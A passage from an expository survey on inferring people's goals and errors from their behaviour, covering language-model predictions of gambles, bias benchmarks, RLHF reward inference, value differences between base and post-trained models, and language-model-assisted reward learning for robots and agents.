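Such small amounts arguably make a mistake more likely. Suppose she has $10,000 in the bank and values her total wealth by the same square-root rule. The certain $50 gives her √10,050, or about 100.250, while the gamble gives her 0.55 × √10,100 + 0.45 × √10,000, or about 100.274. She should then take the gamble, so this kind of caution about her wealth does not explain her choice. But she may hate the thought of turning down $50 and leaving with nothing. Her choice alone doesn't show whether that feeling is one of the things she cares about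 or an obstacle to getting them, so somebody has to decide.

Expected value may not be the right standard even for someone who cares only about money. According to the prompt, people received a tenth of their winnings as a bonus, and nothing if they lost. A problem might offer a choice between $1 for certain and an even chance of winning or losing $10. The certain dollar has the higher expected value, but it pays a bonus of only 10 cents, while the gamble pays an average bonus of 50 cents. Someone who took the gamble would therefore depart from the expected-value rule even though they would earn more on average.

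The correlation of 0.48 may therefore reflect a mixture of errors, tastes and sensible responses to the payment rule. This does not affect the finding that the models predicted people's choices poorly, because the finding depends only on what people did. But better predictions would not show which choices were mistakes.

### Later tests and their answer keys

The five models are now several generations old. The problem could have grown since then, because the correlation with expected value was higher in the more capable models and many newer models reason step by step by default. It could also have shrunk, because developers have changed their training methods. GPT-5.4 did well in the study of life stories described earlier, but those choices were very different from gambles.

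In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models from 2023 and 2024 on 16 classic questions about human bias. Each model answered every question 100 times. Six questions were about preferences, such as attitudes to gains and losses, and ten were about beliefs, such as the gambler's fallacy.

Larger and newer models gave more human-like answers about preferences but more rational answers about beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly human-like answers to five of the six preference questions and mostly rational answers to all ten belief questions. GPT-4 gave mostly human-like answers to three of the six and mostly rational answers to eight of the ten. Telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor made its answers somewhat more rational.

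The answer key for the preference questions is based on expected utility theory, which allows for a dislike of risk. One question is a pair of choices from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In the first, you receive $1,000 and then choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In the second, you receive $2,000 and then choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both choices are between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain option in the first and the gamble in the second. Bini and colleagues classify this pattern as human-like and irrational.

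In Bini and colleagues' answer key, the rational answer is the certain option both times. A person who enjoys risk could take the gamble both times and be just as consistent, but that answer falls into a third category, "other", defined as neither rational nor human-like. So the answer key relies on a view about which attitude to risk people should have, as well as on consistency.

The answer key for questions about beliefs is firmer, because most of the answers follow from the rules of probability. Someone who thinks a fair coin is more likely to land tails after five heads is wrong whatever they want. A model that has the correct answer can identify this mistake if it is also given the person's belief, but it has more trouble when it is given only their behaviour. A man who buys a lottery ticket every Friday may overestimate his chances, or he may know the odds and enjoy imagining what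 he would do with the money.

Bini and colleagues also tested only how the models themselves answer, not how they interpret people. The two may be connected. In Liu and colleagues' gambling task, the choices GPT-4o itself made when reasoning step by step matched the highest expected value almost as closely as its predictions about people did, as though people calculated the way it did. If newer models make fewer errors about probability, they may also underestimate how many errors people make, but Bini and colleagues' results do not show whether this happens.

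*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of tasks, including personality questionnaires, reasoning problems, tests of bias and games. It also scores the models' own answers. Larger models generally scored as more rational, but the scoring for several of the games depends on an assumption about what players want. In a one-shot game where players can contribute tokens to a common pool, a model scores as more rational the more tokens it keeps. This assumes that players want only tokens, so a player who gives tokens away because she cares about the others looks like one who has misunderstood the game.

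The beauty contest, another of the games, shows how much an interpreter needs to know about a player's beliefs. In a common version, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If everyone picked at random, the average would be about 50 and the best pick about 33. But if everyone reasoned this way and picked 33, the best pick would be about 22, and repeating the reasoning eventually leads to the equilibrium, zero. Zhou and colleagues have copies of the same model play one another, and score the model by how close its picks come to this equilibrium.

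Zero is usually a poor pick against people. If the others average 36, the winning number is about 24. Players also adjust to their opponents. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which people picked lower numbers against graduate students than against undergraduates. The paper itself studies how people play against language models and finds that they expect the models to be rational.

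A pick of 30 may therefore be a slip by someone who hasn't thought it through, a sound decision by someone who rightly expects little thought from the others, or the result of a false belief, if the player would have picked 5 had she known that her opponents were economists. An interpreter who expects too much of human players would predict numbers too close to zero and mistake the sound decision for a blunder. We can't tell from Zhou and colleagues' scores whether a model does this, because the models play only copies of themselves.

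### Why better prediction does not separate goals from errors

Training a model on records of what people did can help it represent human behaviour more realistically. Liu and colleagues note that Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz did this in 2023 with the same collection of gambles. Their language model predicted choices about as well as earlier machine-learning models built for the purpose. Centaur, first released in 2024, extends the approach to people's choices in many psychology experiments.

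This kind of training raises the probability that the model assigns to each recorded choice. In its usual form, it minimises

−Σ log P(choice | situation).

This formula contains neither a reward function nor a planner. A model trained on the woman's lunches would learn to predict salad in the evening and cake at noon. It would get the same score whether it represented her as someone who prefers salad but gives in to temptation at the counter, as someone who prefers cake but chooses salad for appearances, or only as a list of past lunches.

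*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015), published long before Centaur, describes someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A model can correctly predict each cigarette this person smokes and still fail to identify what they value.

In many of the experiments used to train Centaur, the goal is arguably known, because researchers pay people for correct answers. The records then show how people fail to achieve a known goal, which is information about planners. A model trained on them could help to estimate rates of the kind used earlier, such as how often people who want salad give in at the counter. This is an advantage over a model that expects everyone to calculate. But it depends on the experimenters being right about what participants want. If they assume that participants want only money, the model will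 learn to treat caution about risk as a failure. Everyday choices, like that of the woman in the canteen, also lack a payment that would establish the person's goal.

Liu and colleagues suggest training some models to match how people behave and others to match how people expect one another to behave. Neither would be enough for the woman's interpreter, because the first kind would not determine what she wants and the second would be right only when her colleagues' expectations are right.

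### Biases written in by hand

Evans and colleagues wrote particular kinds of error into the planner. Their agents can have false beliefs, and can be inconsistent over time because they discount the future hyperbolically. In a simple version, the value of a reward delayed by d steps is multiplied by 1/(1 + d). If each step is a day, such an agent takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

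This bias can produce the same lapse every day without any random errors. Suppose the woman's cake is worth 4 as soon as she eats it, and her salad is worth 6 one step later, when she feels better for it. When she orders, two steps before she reaches the counter, the cake is worth 4/3, or about 1.3, and the salad 6/4 = 1.5, so she orders the salad. At the counter, the cake is worth 4 and the salad 6/2 = 3, so she takes the cake, even though she values the salad more before discounting.

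Evans and colleagues distinguish two kinds of agent with this bias. In their example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by a route that passes a doughnut shop, and ends up in the shop. She is "naive", meaning that she doesn't foresee her change of mind. Beth is "sophisticated", meaning that she expects to be tempted, so she takes a longer route to avoid the shop. The detour is evidence that Beth would rather not eat doughnuts, because someone who wanted them would have little reason to walk further to avoid them.

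Their program uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, strength of discounting and random error, given the route. In one test, a person ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, after a detour like Beth's. The program gave a 59 per cent probability that the person preferred the café. A version without the bias inferred that the person preferred doughnuts and attributed the café trip to random error.

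The researchers had no independent record of what these imaginary people wanted, so they compared the program with human judges. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 per cent thought the person preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this is barely distinguishable from an even split. In another experiment, judges who had already seen the person walk to the café twice rated temptation the best explanation for why the person ended up at the doughnut shop. When other judges had no such history and didn't know what the person believed, they more often suggested that the person hadn't known about a nearer shop or preferred the one they chose.

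So people do not always assume that others are rational. They consider temptation and ignorance when a story gives them reason to, and the cards with sweets gave them none. A fair test of a language model would therefore use stories like these as well as gambles. But if the test used the judges' opinions as its answer key, it would measure agreement with people, as Liu and colleagues' second task does. Evans and colleagues themselves say that finding alternatives to this standard is a priority.

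Their approach has the advantage that anyone can see which errors it allows for and what it treats as a preference. For instance, it defines a person's preferences as the values before discounting, so in the canteen it counts the evening order as what the woman prefers. Somebody who thought that wanting things soon was part of what she values could interpret the same formula differently and conclude that she prefers the cake.

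The program can use only the explanations built into it. It doesn't include an agent who orders salad because colleagues can see the list, so it would attribute the woman's lunches to temptation with great confidence. A language model would probably mention the colleagues without being asked, so it could suggest errors and motives to add to such a program. The program would still need a prior probability for each one before it could compare the two explanations.

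## Base models and post-trained models as sources of assumptions about values

An interpreter who wants to get those probabilities from a language model must first choose between a base model and a post-trained one. The two may well lead to different interpretations of the woman's lunches.

### Which writer a base model continues

The case for a base model is that nobody has graded its interpretations of people's behaviour. Its corpus includes writing by dieters, chefs, doctors and novelists, and a model that predicts this text well has to allow for all their views. If 30 per cent of people who write about such a lunch think the woman wanted cake all along, a good base model should give that interpretation about 30 per cent of the time, so the interpreter can see how far the writers disagree.

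But a base model's interpretation of behaviour depends on whose text it is continuing, as with the slimming newsletter and the restaurant review. The interpreter could try many opening texts and average the results, but would have to decide how much weight to give each kind of writer. Weighting writers by their share of the corpus is also a choice, and it favours people who write a lot.

A base model can even replace the values in a text it is summarising. In *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined summaries of laws, speeches and philosophical works written by a 2021 version of the base GPT-3. The model turned Australia's firearm policy into a threat to liberty, Simone de Beauvoir's feminist critique into dating advice based on fixed differences between the sexes, and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel into a case for immigration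 control. Its summaries of United Nations documents preserved the original values better, perhaps because many countries had already agreed on the wording.

A summary of a speech is partly a claim about what the speaker wants, so an interpreter should worry about errors like these. Someone who read only the summary of Merkel's appeal would attribute nearly the opposite goal to her. But the evidence comes from one early model, whose general weakness at summarising may explain some of the errors.

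### Why a post-trained model gives steadier answers

A post-trained model doesn't need an opening that implies a writer, because its developers have trained it to answer as one consistent assistant. Part of this steadiness comes from the mathematics of training on human comparisons. Developers usually maximise the average score from a reward model, minus a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Christian and colleagues give the ideal result, which real training only approximates:

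π₂(y | x) = π₁(y | x) × exp(λ × r(x, y)) / Z(x).

Here π₁(y | x) is the probability that the original model gives answer y to prompt x, π₂ is the same probability for the new model, and r is the reward model's score. Z(x) makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The developer chooses λ, and a larger λ allows the scores to change the original model's probabilities more.

Suppose the original model answers "she wants the salad" 60 per cent of the time and "she wants the cake" 40 per cent of the time. Raters prefer the salad answer three times in four, perhaps because it sounds kinder, so the reward model scores it higher by log 3, or about 1.1. If λ is 1, the odds on the salad answer rise from 1.5 to 4.5, and the new model gives it 82 per cent of the time. If λ is 3, the odds rise to about 40, and the new model gives it 98 per cent of the time. The extra confidence comes from the raters' taste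 and the developer's choice of λ, not from any new evidence about the woman.

The raters may have preferred the salad answer because it was more plausible. Whether their preferences deserve this much influence depends partly on whether they have stable preferences. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that raters often do not, because people will answer a question without holding an opinion on it, or form one on the spot from how it is worded. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Developers can therefore change what a model learns to approve of by choosing which annotators to keep.

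The effect of post-training also seems to differ between developers. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base and post-trained models on dilemmas that set personal preference against cultural custom. Post-training made Llama and Qwen more willing to allow the personal preference, but had no such clear effect on other model families. The paper relates this difference to the developers' published descriptions of their training, but notes that the comparison doesn't prove a cause. If the custom at the woman's office is to eat what one ordered, a model more willing to allow personal preference might be more likely to treat the cake as her choice rather than a lapse.

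### Post-training is already reward inference

When raters compare answers, developers see only which answer each rater picked. They have to infer a reward function from this behaviour, so they face the same problem as the woman's interpreter. The usual solution, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes it, is to fit scores under the assumption that

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

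This is the noisy-rationality formula for a choice between two options, with β set to 1.

Consulting the post-trained model is therefore somewhat circular. The interpreter gave up noisy rationality because it can't represent a mistake that someone makes every day, and then turned to the model for a better account of human error. But the developers had already assumed noisy rationality to decide which answers the model should give, so any mistake that raters made regularly went into the model as a preference. The interpreter is unknowingly relying again on the assumption that seemed inadequate for the woman.

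*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) illustrates such a mistake with a well-known puzzle about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If three in four raters make this mistake, the fitted reward is higher for the wrong answer than for the right one by log 3.

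*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that the standard formula also assumes every annotator has the same underlying preferences. A common improvement lets β vary from person to person, but the review points out that the same person may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and unreliable on others.

Horter and colleagues let β vary with each comparison. They use a language model to estimate the probability that a cognitive bias explains the rater's choice, then lower β when that probability is high, so that the comparison has less influence. They tested this on questions designed to provoke biases, usually with three biased labels for every unbiased one. The resulting models chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained in the usual way.

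The correction depends on the judge telling biased comparisons from sound ones. While two answers have equal scores, each comparison's pull on them is proportional to β. Suppose three biased comparisons favour one answer and one sound comparison favours the other. If the judge gives each biased comparison a β of 0.1 and the sound one 0.9, the total pulls are 0.3 and 0.9, so the sound answer wins. If the judge swaps these values, the pulls are 2.7 and 0.1, and the biased answer wins by more than it would have without the correction.

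Horter and colleagues used two post-trained models, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking and Mistral-7B-Instruct, as judges. Models that developers had adjusted to human judgements were therefore used to decide which human judgements to discount. This works for questions like Linda's, because logic or statistics supplies an answer. The researchers also had about 20 labelled examples of each bias, which they used to correct judges whose judgements went in the wrong direction. Logic and statistics can't settle which of two rival accounts of a woman's lunch is right, and whichever account the judge labelled biased would lose its influence.

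The circularity is limited because the developers' assumption is about how raters choose between answers, not how the woman chooses lunch. A post-trained model can still use what it learned in pretraining to describe temptation well. The reasoning would assume its own conclusion only if someone cited the model's answers as proof that the raters had been noisily rational. Developers also use demonstrations, critiques and written principles, which rest on other assumptions. Developers who train on demonstrations, for instance, assume that the people who wrote them knew what a good answer looks like.

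### Freedom and love

A base model avoids the raters' errors, but post-training may not remove the base model's leanings, because the reward models it uses can share them. Christian and colleagues found this in the ten reward models described earlier.

They used 54 differently worded prompts, 27 asking for the best thing ever in a single word and 27 asking for the worst. They then looked at how each reward model ranked words from a list that psychologists had compiled and tested. The list includes words of "agency", such as "success" and "skills", which concern individual goals, and words of "communion", such as "love" and "friends", which concern relationships.

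When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama models favoured agency words more than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models favoured communion words more. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. This reversal is important because a model that was merely more likely to produce certain words would rank them higher in both cases.

The averages were about four tenths of a standard deviation apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). If the rankings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen ranking from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61 per cent of the time, so the families overlap a good deal. Even the Llama models averaged more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers, 3.67 against 2.33. The Gemma models had five communion words and no agency words.

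A second list, of moral words, gave less clear results. On the positive prompts, Llama models favoured words of authority and fairness, and Gemma models favoured words of care, loyalty and sanctity. But the differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity went in the same direction when the models were asked for the worst thing, so those differences may reflect habits of vocabulary more than values.

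Christian and colleagues traced the split to pretraining by examining the probabilities that two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, gave to 82 of the nouns. The base models differed in this way even though models may come to represent most objects similarly.

### Reading the difference between two models as a reward

Christian and colleagues also describe the difference between two language models as if it were itself a reward model. The formula for post-training gives the new model π₂ when we know the old model π₁ and the reward r. If we know both models instead, we can solve for the reward. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

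log π₂(y | x) = log π₁(y | x) + λ × r(x, y) − log Z(x),

and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = (1/λ) × log [π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)] + (1/λ) × log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect how the answers rank. Apart from that term and the scale λ, the implicit reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities. It shows what someone would have had to reward to turn the first model into the second, whether or not anyone did.

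Suppose that, when asked for the greatest thing ever, Gemma gives "Love" a probability of 0.6 and "Freedom" 0.1, while Llama gives them 0.2 and 0.5. (These numbers are invented.) If λ is 1, the reward that turns Gemma into Llama is log 5 (about 1.6) for "Freedom" and log ⅓ (about −1.1) for "Love". The reward that turns Llama into Gemma has the same values with opposite signs, so each model looks like the result of training the other on a reward.

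The log ratio can be large even for answers that neither model would ever produce. If a meaningless string has a probability of one in a billion in Gemma and one in a million in Llama, its log ratio is 6.9, far above that of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. "Freedom" then scores about 0.48 and "Love" about −0.44, while the meaningless string scores almost zero. To check the measure, they trained Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "tradition", and the measure picked out all ten.

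They then applied it to the small post-trained versions of Gemma and Llama, ranking all 85,517 tokens (words or parts of words) that the two models share. "Freedom" ranked first, with a score of 0.50, and "Love" ranked second from last, with −0.39. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, and the gap generally grew with model size. Because these models were post-trained, that training may have contributed to the gap, although the split in the word lists was already there in the pretrained versions.

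The token in last place, below "Love", was a pair of asterisks, which makes text bold. The log ratio reflects every difference in behaviour, so a human reader has to judge that "Love" expresses a value and the asterisks a formatting habit. The method treats a model's probabilities as the result of noisily pursuing a reward, so it shares the usual difficulty of reward inference, which is that the probabilities alone can't establish whether the reward represents values.

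### How far more comparisons remove the difference

In the reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves, about 100,000 comparisons largely removed the gap between Llama and Gemma, but not the gap with Qwen. In copies saved during a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between Llama and Gemma was widest at the start, narrowed at first, and levelled off after about a third of the training without closing.

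The Gemma and Llama families moved towards each other. The Gemma model came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama model came to score "marriages" higher and "accuracy" lower. Qwen leaned towards communion even more strongly than Gemma, and this tendency seemed to grow during training.

Christian and colleagues note that one-word answers restrict the questions anyone can ask, although earlier work found similar patterns in somewhat longer answers. They also note that they studied few model families and that their own training runs used models of only two or three billion parameters. They followed only agency and communion through training, and removing differences along many dimensions of value might take more data. A further problem for reward inference is that a model can score "Freedom" highly without predicting that other people want freedom.

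*Inside you are many wolves* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a study of politeness, found that the starting model had a similar influence. Murthy and colleagues gave language models stories in which someone has to comment on a friend's cake, painting or recital. The speaker privately rates it from one to five stars, then chooses among phrases such as "amazing", "not bad" and "terrible". The researchers fitted a model from psychology that weighs three aims: telling the truth, being kind, and appearing to be truthful or kind.

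The study tracked these weights through training for eight combinations of starting model, feedback data and training method. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and the choice between Qwen and Llama seemed to matter more than the choice of data or method. Both starting models had already had some post-training, so the study can't separate the effect of the pretraining corpus from that of the developers' earlier choices. The fitted psychological model also assumes that the speaker is noisily rational.

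### Predicting people and reading their goals

No published study appears to have directly compared base and post-trained models as interpreters by giving both the same stories and asking what the people in them want. The commenter who repeated Armstrong's chess prompts made only an informal comparison, with very old models.

The closest large study, *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026), is about predicting choices. It compared 120 base models with their post-trained counterparts on 10,050 decisions that people made while bargaining, negotiating, deciding whether to trust a seller, or playing the same simple game repeatedly. The base model predicted people's choices better in 213 of the 235 valid comparisons. It also usually predicted better when both models received identical prompts, and when the prompt asked the model to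 predict what a human would do.

The result reversed for games that people played only once, where post-trained models won about four comparisons for every one they lost, and for choices between lotteries, where they won about two. They also did better in the first round of the repeated games. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training moves predictions towards how people ought to act. This helps when people act roughly that way, but fails once they start to reward and punish each other for earlier rounds. Post-training may not be the only cause of the excessive rationality that Liu and colleagues found, since base models predicted choices between lotteries even worse.

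An interpreter using the inverted procedure, which predicts how someone with a given goal would behave, might therefore prefer a base model when the people involved have a long history with each other. But a buyer who turns down a profitable offer after an insulting one may value revenge, or may have lost his temper and regret it. A base model can predict the refusal without distinguishing between these explanations.

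*Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering* (2026) comes closer to attributing goals. It trained models to infer the intent behind a user's question before answering it. Post-trained models started with higher rewards and learned faster than base models, but their final answers scored only about 2 per cent higher on average. These scores rate the answers, so they don't show whether either kind of model identified the intent correctly. A person who asks a question has also revealed much more about what they want than the woman with the cake has.

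### The preferences of the models themselves

Post-trained models behave as if they had preferences, which might affect how they interpret people's behaviour. GPT-4o's predictions about gamblers, for instance, were close to its own choices. Recent studies show that such preferences are varied and hard to measure.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve post-trained models to choose between investments with different average returns and risks. They valued each investment as

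V = μ − b(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the average return, σ is the standard deviation of the return, and b is the model's aversion to risk. All twelve models were averse to risk, but b ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B.

This difference can reverse a choice between two ordinary investments. Suppose one has a return of 6 per cent and a standard deviation of 20, and the other has a return of 12 per cent and a standard deviation of 35. The formula ranks the riskier one higher whenever b is below about 0.0064, which is true of Qwen's estimated b but not Ministral's. If a woman chose the safer investment and an interpreter asked each model whether she had made a mistake, the models would give opposite answers if they judged by their own tastes. Buchanan and Foster did not test whether a model's taste carries over to its judgements of others.

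The models' choices also depended on things that shouldn't matter. When both options were the same investment, most models strongly favoured one of the two labels. Adding a third investment that was worse than the other two changed the odds of choosing one of those two over the other. To estimate b, the researchers swapped the labels and averaged the results, which treats the preference for a label as an error. This is surely right, but it is still a normative assumption. They also trained one Llama model towards two chosen levels of risk aversion, and its later choices matched the targets closely, so developers can apparently train a model to have a particular attitude to risk.

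A model's answers in one setting may also be a poor guide to how it behaves in another. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, gave three recent models fifteen tests of the kind economists use to measure people's preferences, such as dividing money or paying to help the environment. The models then played three games in which their own earnings could conflict with a partner's or with an environmental goal.

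In the tests, all three models gave about equal weight to their own earnings and the other person's. In the games, the weight on the partner's earnings fell close to zero, and the weight on the environment was also lower. Predictions based on the tests consistently underestimated how much the models would earn for themselves. Preferences fitted to one game better predicted play in the others than the tests did.

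The models professed generosity but contributed little in the games, perhaps because the prompt for each game disclosed the rule that the partner would follow, which may have made the partner seem less like a person. Abels and colleagues also acknowledge that a small contribution could come from caring little about others, failing to plan ahead, or giving less weight to later rewards. To separate these explanations, they assume a form of noisy rationality with several added kinds of error, and start from priors that favour good planning. Anyone who infers what a language model wants therefore needs a normative assumption, just as the woman's interpreter does.

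### When two models disagree

Suppose one model gives an 80 per cent probability that a woman with these lunches wants the salad, and another gives 40 per cent. If there is a fact about what each such woman wants, then a definite share of them want the salad. At most one figure can match that share, and both may be wrong.

The choice of model can determine what a helper does. In the earlier example where overruling the woman had a downside, the helper would intervene only if the probability that she wanted the salad was above 75 per cent. It would hold her to her order if it used the first model's estimate, but leave her alone if it used the second's. Averaging their estimates gives 60 per cent, so the helper would also leave her alone. However, a simple average assumes that we should trust both models equally.

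Observing more lunch choices can't show which model's prior is correct, and neither can training both models on more comparisons until they agree. The Llama and Gemma reward models moved closer together as they were trained on raters' choices, and they would have done the same if the raters had been wrong. Consulting both models does at least show that one of the priors must be mistaken, which neither model's answer would show alone.

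## What happens when pretrained models fix the reward for robots and agents

A person can show a robot arm what to do only a few times, and many reward functions can explain so few demonstrations. Several recent systems therefore use a pretrained language or vision model to choose among the reward functions, and a robot or agent then acts to maximise the chosen reward. The model's influence on the choice varies between systems, but the model always adds an assumption that the demonstrations don't contain.

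### A mug, a laptop and the shortest path

In *Masked IRL*, a robot arm carries a mug of coffee across a scene with a table, a laptop and a person. Someone guides the arm along a wide curve and says "Stay away". They may be protecting the laptop, they may dislike having the arm close to them, or they may prefer curved paths. The method infers what they meant in three steps.

1. GPT-5 receives a description of the scene, the instruction, the path the person showed and the shortest path between the same two points. It has to explain how the two paths differ, and it returns one or more clearer commands, such as "Stay away from the laptop".
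2. GPT-4o reads the clearer command and marks each of the 19 numbers that describe the scene as relevant or irrelevant. For the laptop command, it should mark only the positions of the gripper and the laptop as relevant.
3. Training fits a reward function to the demonstrations, with a penalty whenever the reward depends on an irrelevant number.

To calculate the penalty, the program adds random noise to one irrelevant number at a time and measures how far the reward moves. Training then minimises

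L_IRL + λ × L_mask,

where L_IRL measures how badly the reward function explains the demonstrations, L_mask is the penalty, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Suppose the reward in some position is 5, and it drops to 4.6 when the program shifts the person slightly. If GPT-4o has marked the person as irrelevant, this adds 0.4 to the penalty, so training pushes the reward function towards ignoring where the person is.

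A cruder method sets the numbers marked irrelevant to zero. If the language model wrongly marks the laptop as irrelevant, this method can never learn anything about the laptop, whereas strong evidence from the demonstrations can outweigh a penalty. The cruder method did poorly in tests that used the language model's own marks.

Most of these tests used simulated people. Each person liked, disliked or ignored each of five features of the arm's path, such as its distance from the laptop and the angle of the mug, which gives 242 possible preferences, excluding indifference to all five. The tests measured how often the learned reward function picked the better of two paths. Masked IRL did up to 15 per cent better than a system that received the same instructions but no marks, and needed up to 4.7 times less data.

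GPT-5's clarifications included the right meaning 76.4 per cent of the time. Clarifying ambiguous commands raised the share of numbers GPT-4o marked as relevant that were in fact relevant from 53 per cent to about 71 per cent. In a test on a real robot arm, two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. The paths chosen with GPT-4o's marks had 45 per cent less regret than those chosen by the system without marks.

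The normative assumption enters in the first step, which uses the shortest path as a neutral baseline and treats any departure from it as a sign of what the person wants. If someone swings wide around a laptop because of a stiff elbow, the robot will learn to avoid laptops. The third step adds the usual assumption that the demonstrator is noisily rational. The language model determines which features can matter to a person, but nothing in the method identifies the person's mistakes.

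It would fail for the woman in the canteen, who wants the salad but lapses every day, because noisy rationality can't represent a mistake she makes daily, whatever marks are chosen.

### Reward functions written as code

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model a larger role, having it write the whole reward function as a Python program that people can read.

Given a few expert demonstrations and some random behaviour, the language model writes a set of programs that should give high scores to the expert's states and low scores to everything else. An evolutionary search then improves the programs. In each round, the language model receives the code of some of the better programs and situations they scored wrongly, and writes corrected versions. Only the best programs go on to the next round. In some experiments, a learning agent also trained with the winning program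 as its reward, and the agent's behaviour was added to the examples that should score low. This can expose loopholes, because an agent that has found one will behave unlike the expert and still score well.

The table shows how often agents succeeded at some of the tasks in BabyAI, a simulated grid world. GAIL is an established method that trains a neural network to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's. GAIL had 2,000 demonstrations per task, and GRACE had eight.

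| Task | Agent trained on the true reward | GRACE | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Open the door that matches the key | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Place an object between two others | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Sort two balls into the right rooms | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several tasks with one reward function | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.31 |

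On a few other tasks, GRACE even beat training on the true reward, probably because the true reward is given only for success, while GRACE's programs can also reward progress. GRACE did less well at controlling simulated bodies with many joints. On the humanoid, it scored about 5,800 to 5,900, while GAIL scored about 6,500 with 200 demonstrations. Sapora and colleagues suspect that language models handle long lists of numbers poorly.

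People can find a reward program's assumptions by reading it. One program, for setting a timer on a phone, gives a reward of 0.2 for opening the timer tab, up to 0.7 more for typing correct digits, and 100 for entering the full time. According to a comment, entering the time counts as success even if the timer has not started. That may be all the task required, but someone boiling an egg wants the timer to run. The program also defaults to one minute if it finds no duration in the instruction.

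Readable code can still be misleading. The paper prints a program for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, that never mentions hopping or moving forward. It adds and subtracts points based on the raw numbers that describe the robot's state, because the expert's numbers tend to differ from a learner's. This is close to the greedy decomposition, which restates the behaviour as the goal. One comment describes a bonus for when the first of these numbers is negative, but the code takes off 2.5 points when the number is −1 and only 2 when it is +1.

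GRACE's main assumption is that the demonstrator's states are good. In BabyAI, it applies this only to the last state of each demonstration, since the game ends when the agent succeeds. Under that rule, the woman in the canteen wants cake, because she chooses it last. If every state counts as good, she wants salad in the evening and cake at noon.

The method has an optional step in which the language model labels which states count as success. The model could count the evening order as a success and the cake as a failure, drawing on what people have written about temptation, as Armstrong proposed. But the search scores a program by how well it separates states labelled good from those labelled bad, so the search would work equally well with the opposite labels.

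GRACE sometimes misread simpler goals too. In the task with two doors, it often wrote programs that ignored the order in which the agent had to open them. In the sorting task, its programs sometimes rewarded picking up both balls and dropping them anywhere. Sapora and colleagues say that adding an example of the failure easily fixes such errors. They can supply that example because they know what the task was. To correct a misreading of what the woman wants this way, someone would have to supply a lunch she doesn't want, and nobody knows which lunch that is.

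### Guessing what the designer had in mind

Both papers tested the inferred rewards against goals the researchers already knew. In the simulated tests of Masked IRL, the preferences were weights the researchers had chosen. The BabyAI demonstrations came from a program that solves the levels optimally, and the phone recordings came from users who had completed their tasks. The ambiguity in the demonstrations was mostly about what the task's designer intended, which a language model could help infer because its training text describes a great many tasks.

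Guessing this well is useful, and GRACE did it with 1/250 as many demonstrations as GAIL. But none of these demonstrators regularly acted against their own goals, so a method could ignore such mistakes without doing worse. The experts who guided the real arm may have made occasional mistakes, but they were following preferences they had been given. High scores on such tasks are therefore evidence that language models know which features of a situation people usually care about. A reward prior also needs knowledge of planners, and the scores are hardly evidence of that.

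### A value, or something that came with it

Even the evidence about features is mixed. Suppose a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment, and all of them happen to be family doctors. An assistant could conclude that the patient wants explanations or wants family doctors. The *Deep Value Benchmark* uses this example to introduce its test of which kind of conclusion language models draw.

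In the test, a model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user between two AI assistants. The preferred assistant always combines a value v₁ with a surface feature s₁, and the rejected one combines v₂ with s₂. For example, the user might always prefer an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally to one that is fair and writes informally. The model then has to predict the user's choice when the pairings are swapped, between an assistant with v₁ and s₂ and one with v₂ and s₁. If it predicts that the user will choose the first, it has followed the value rather than the surface feature.

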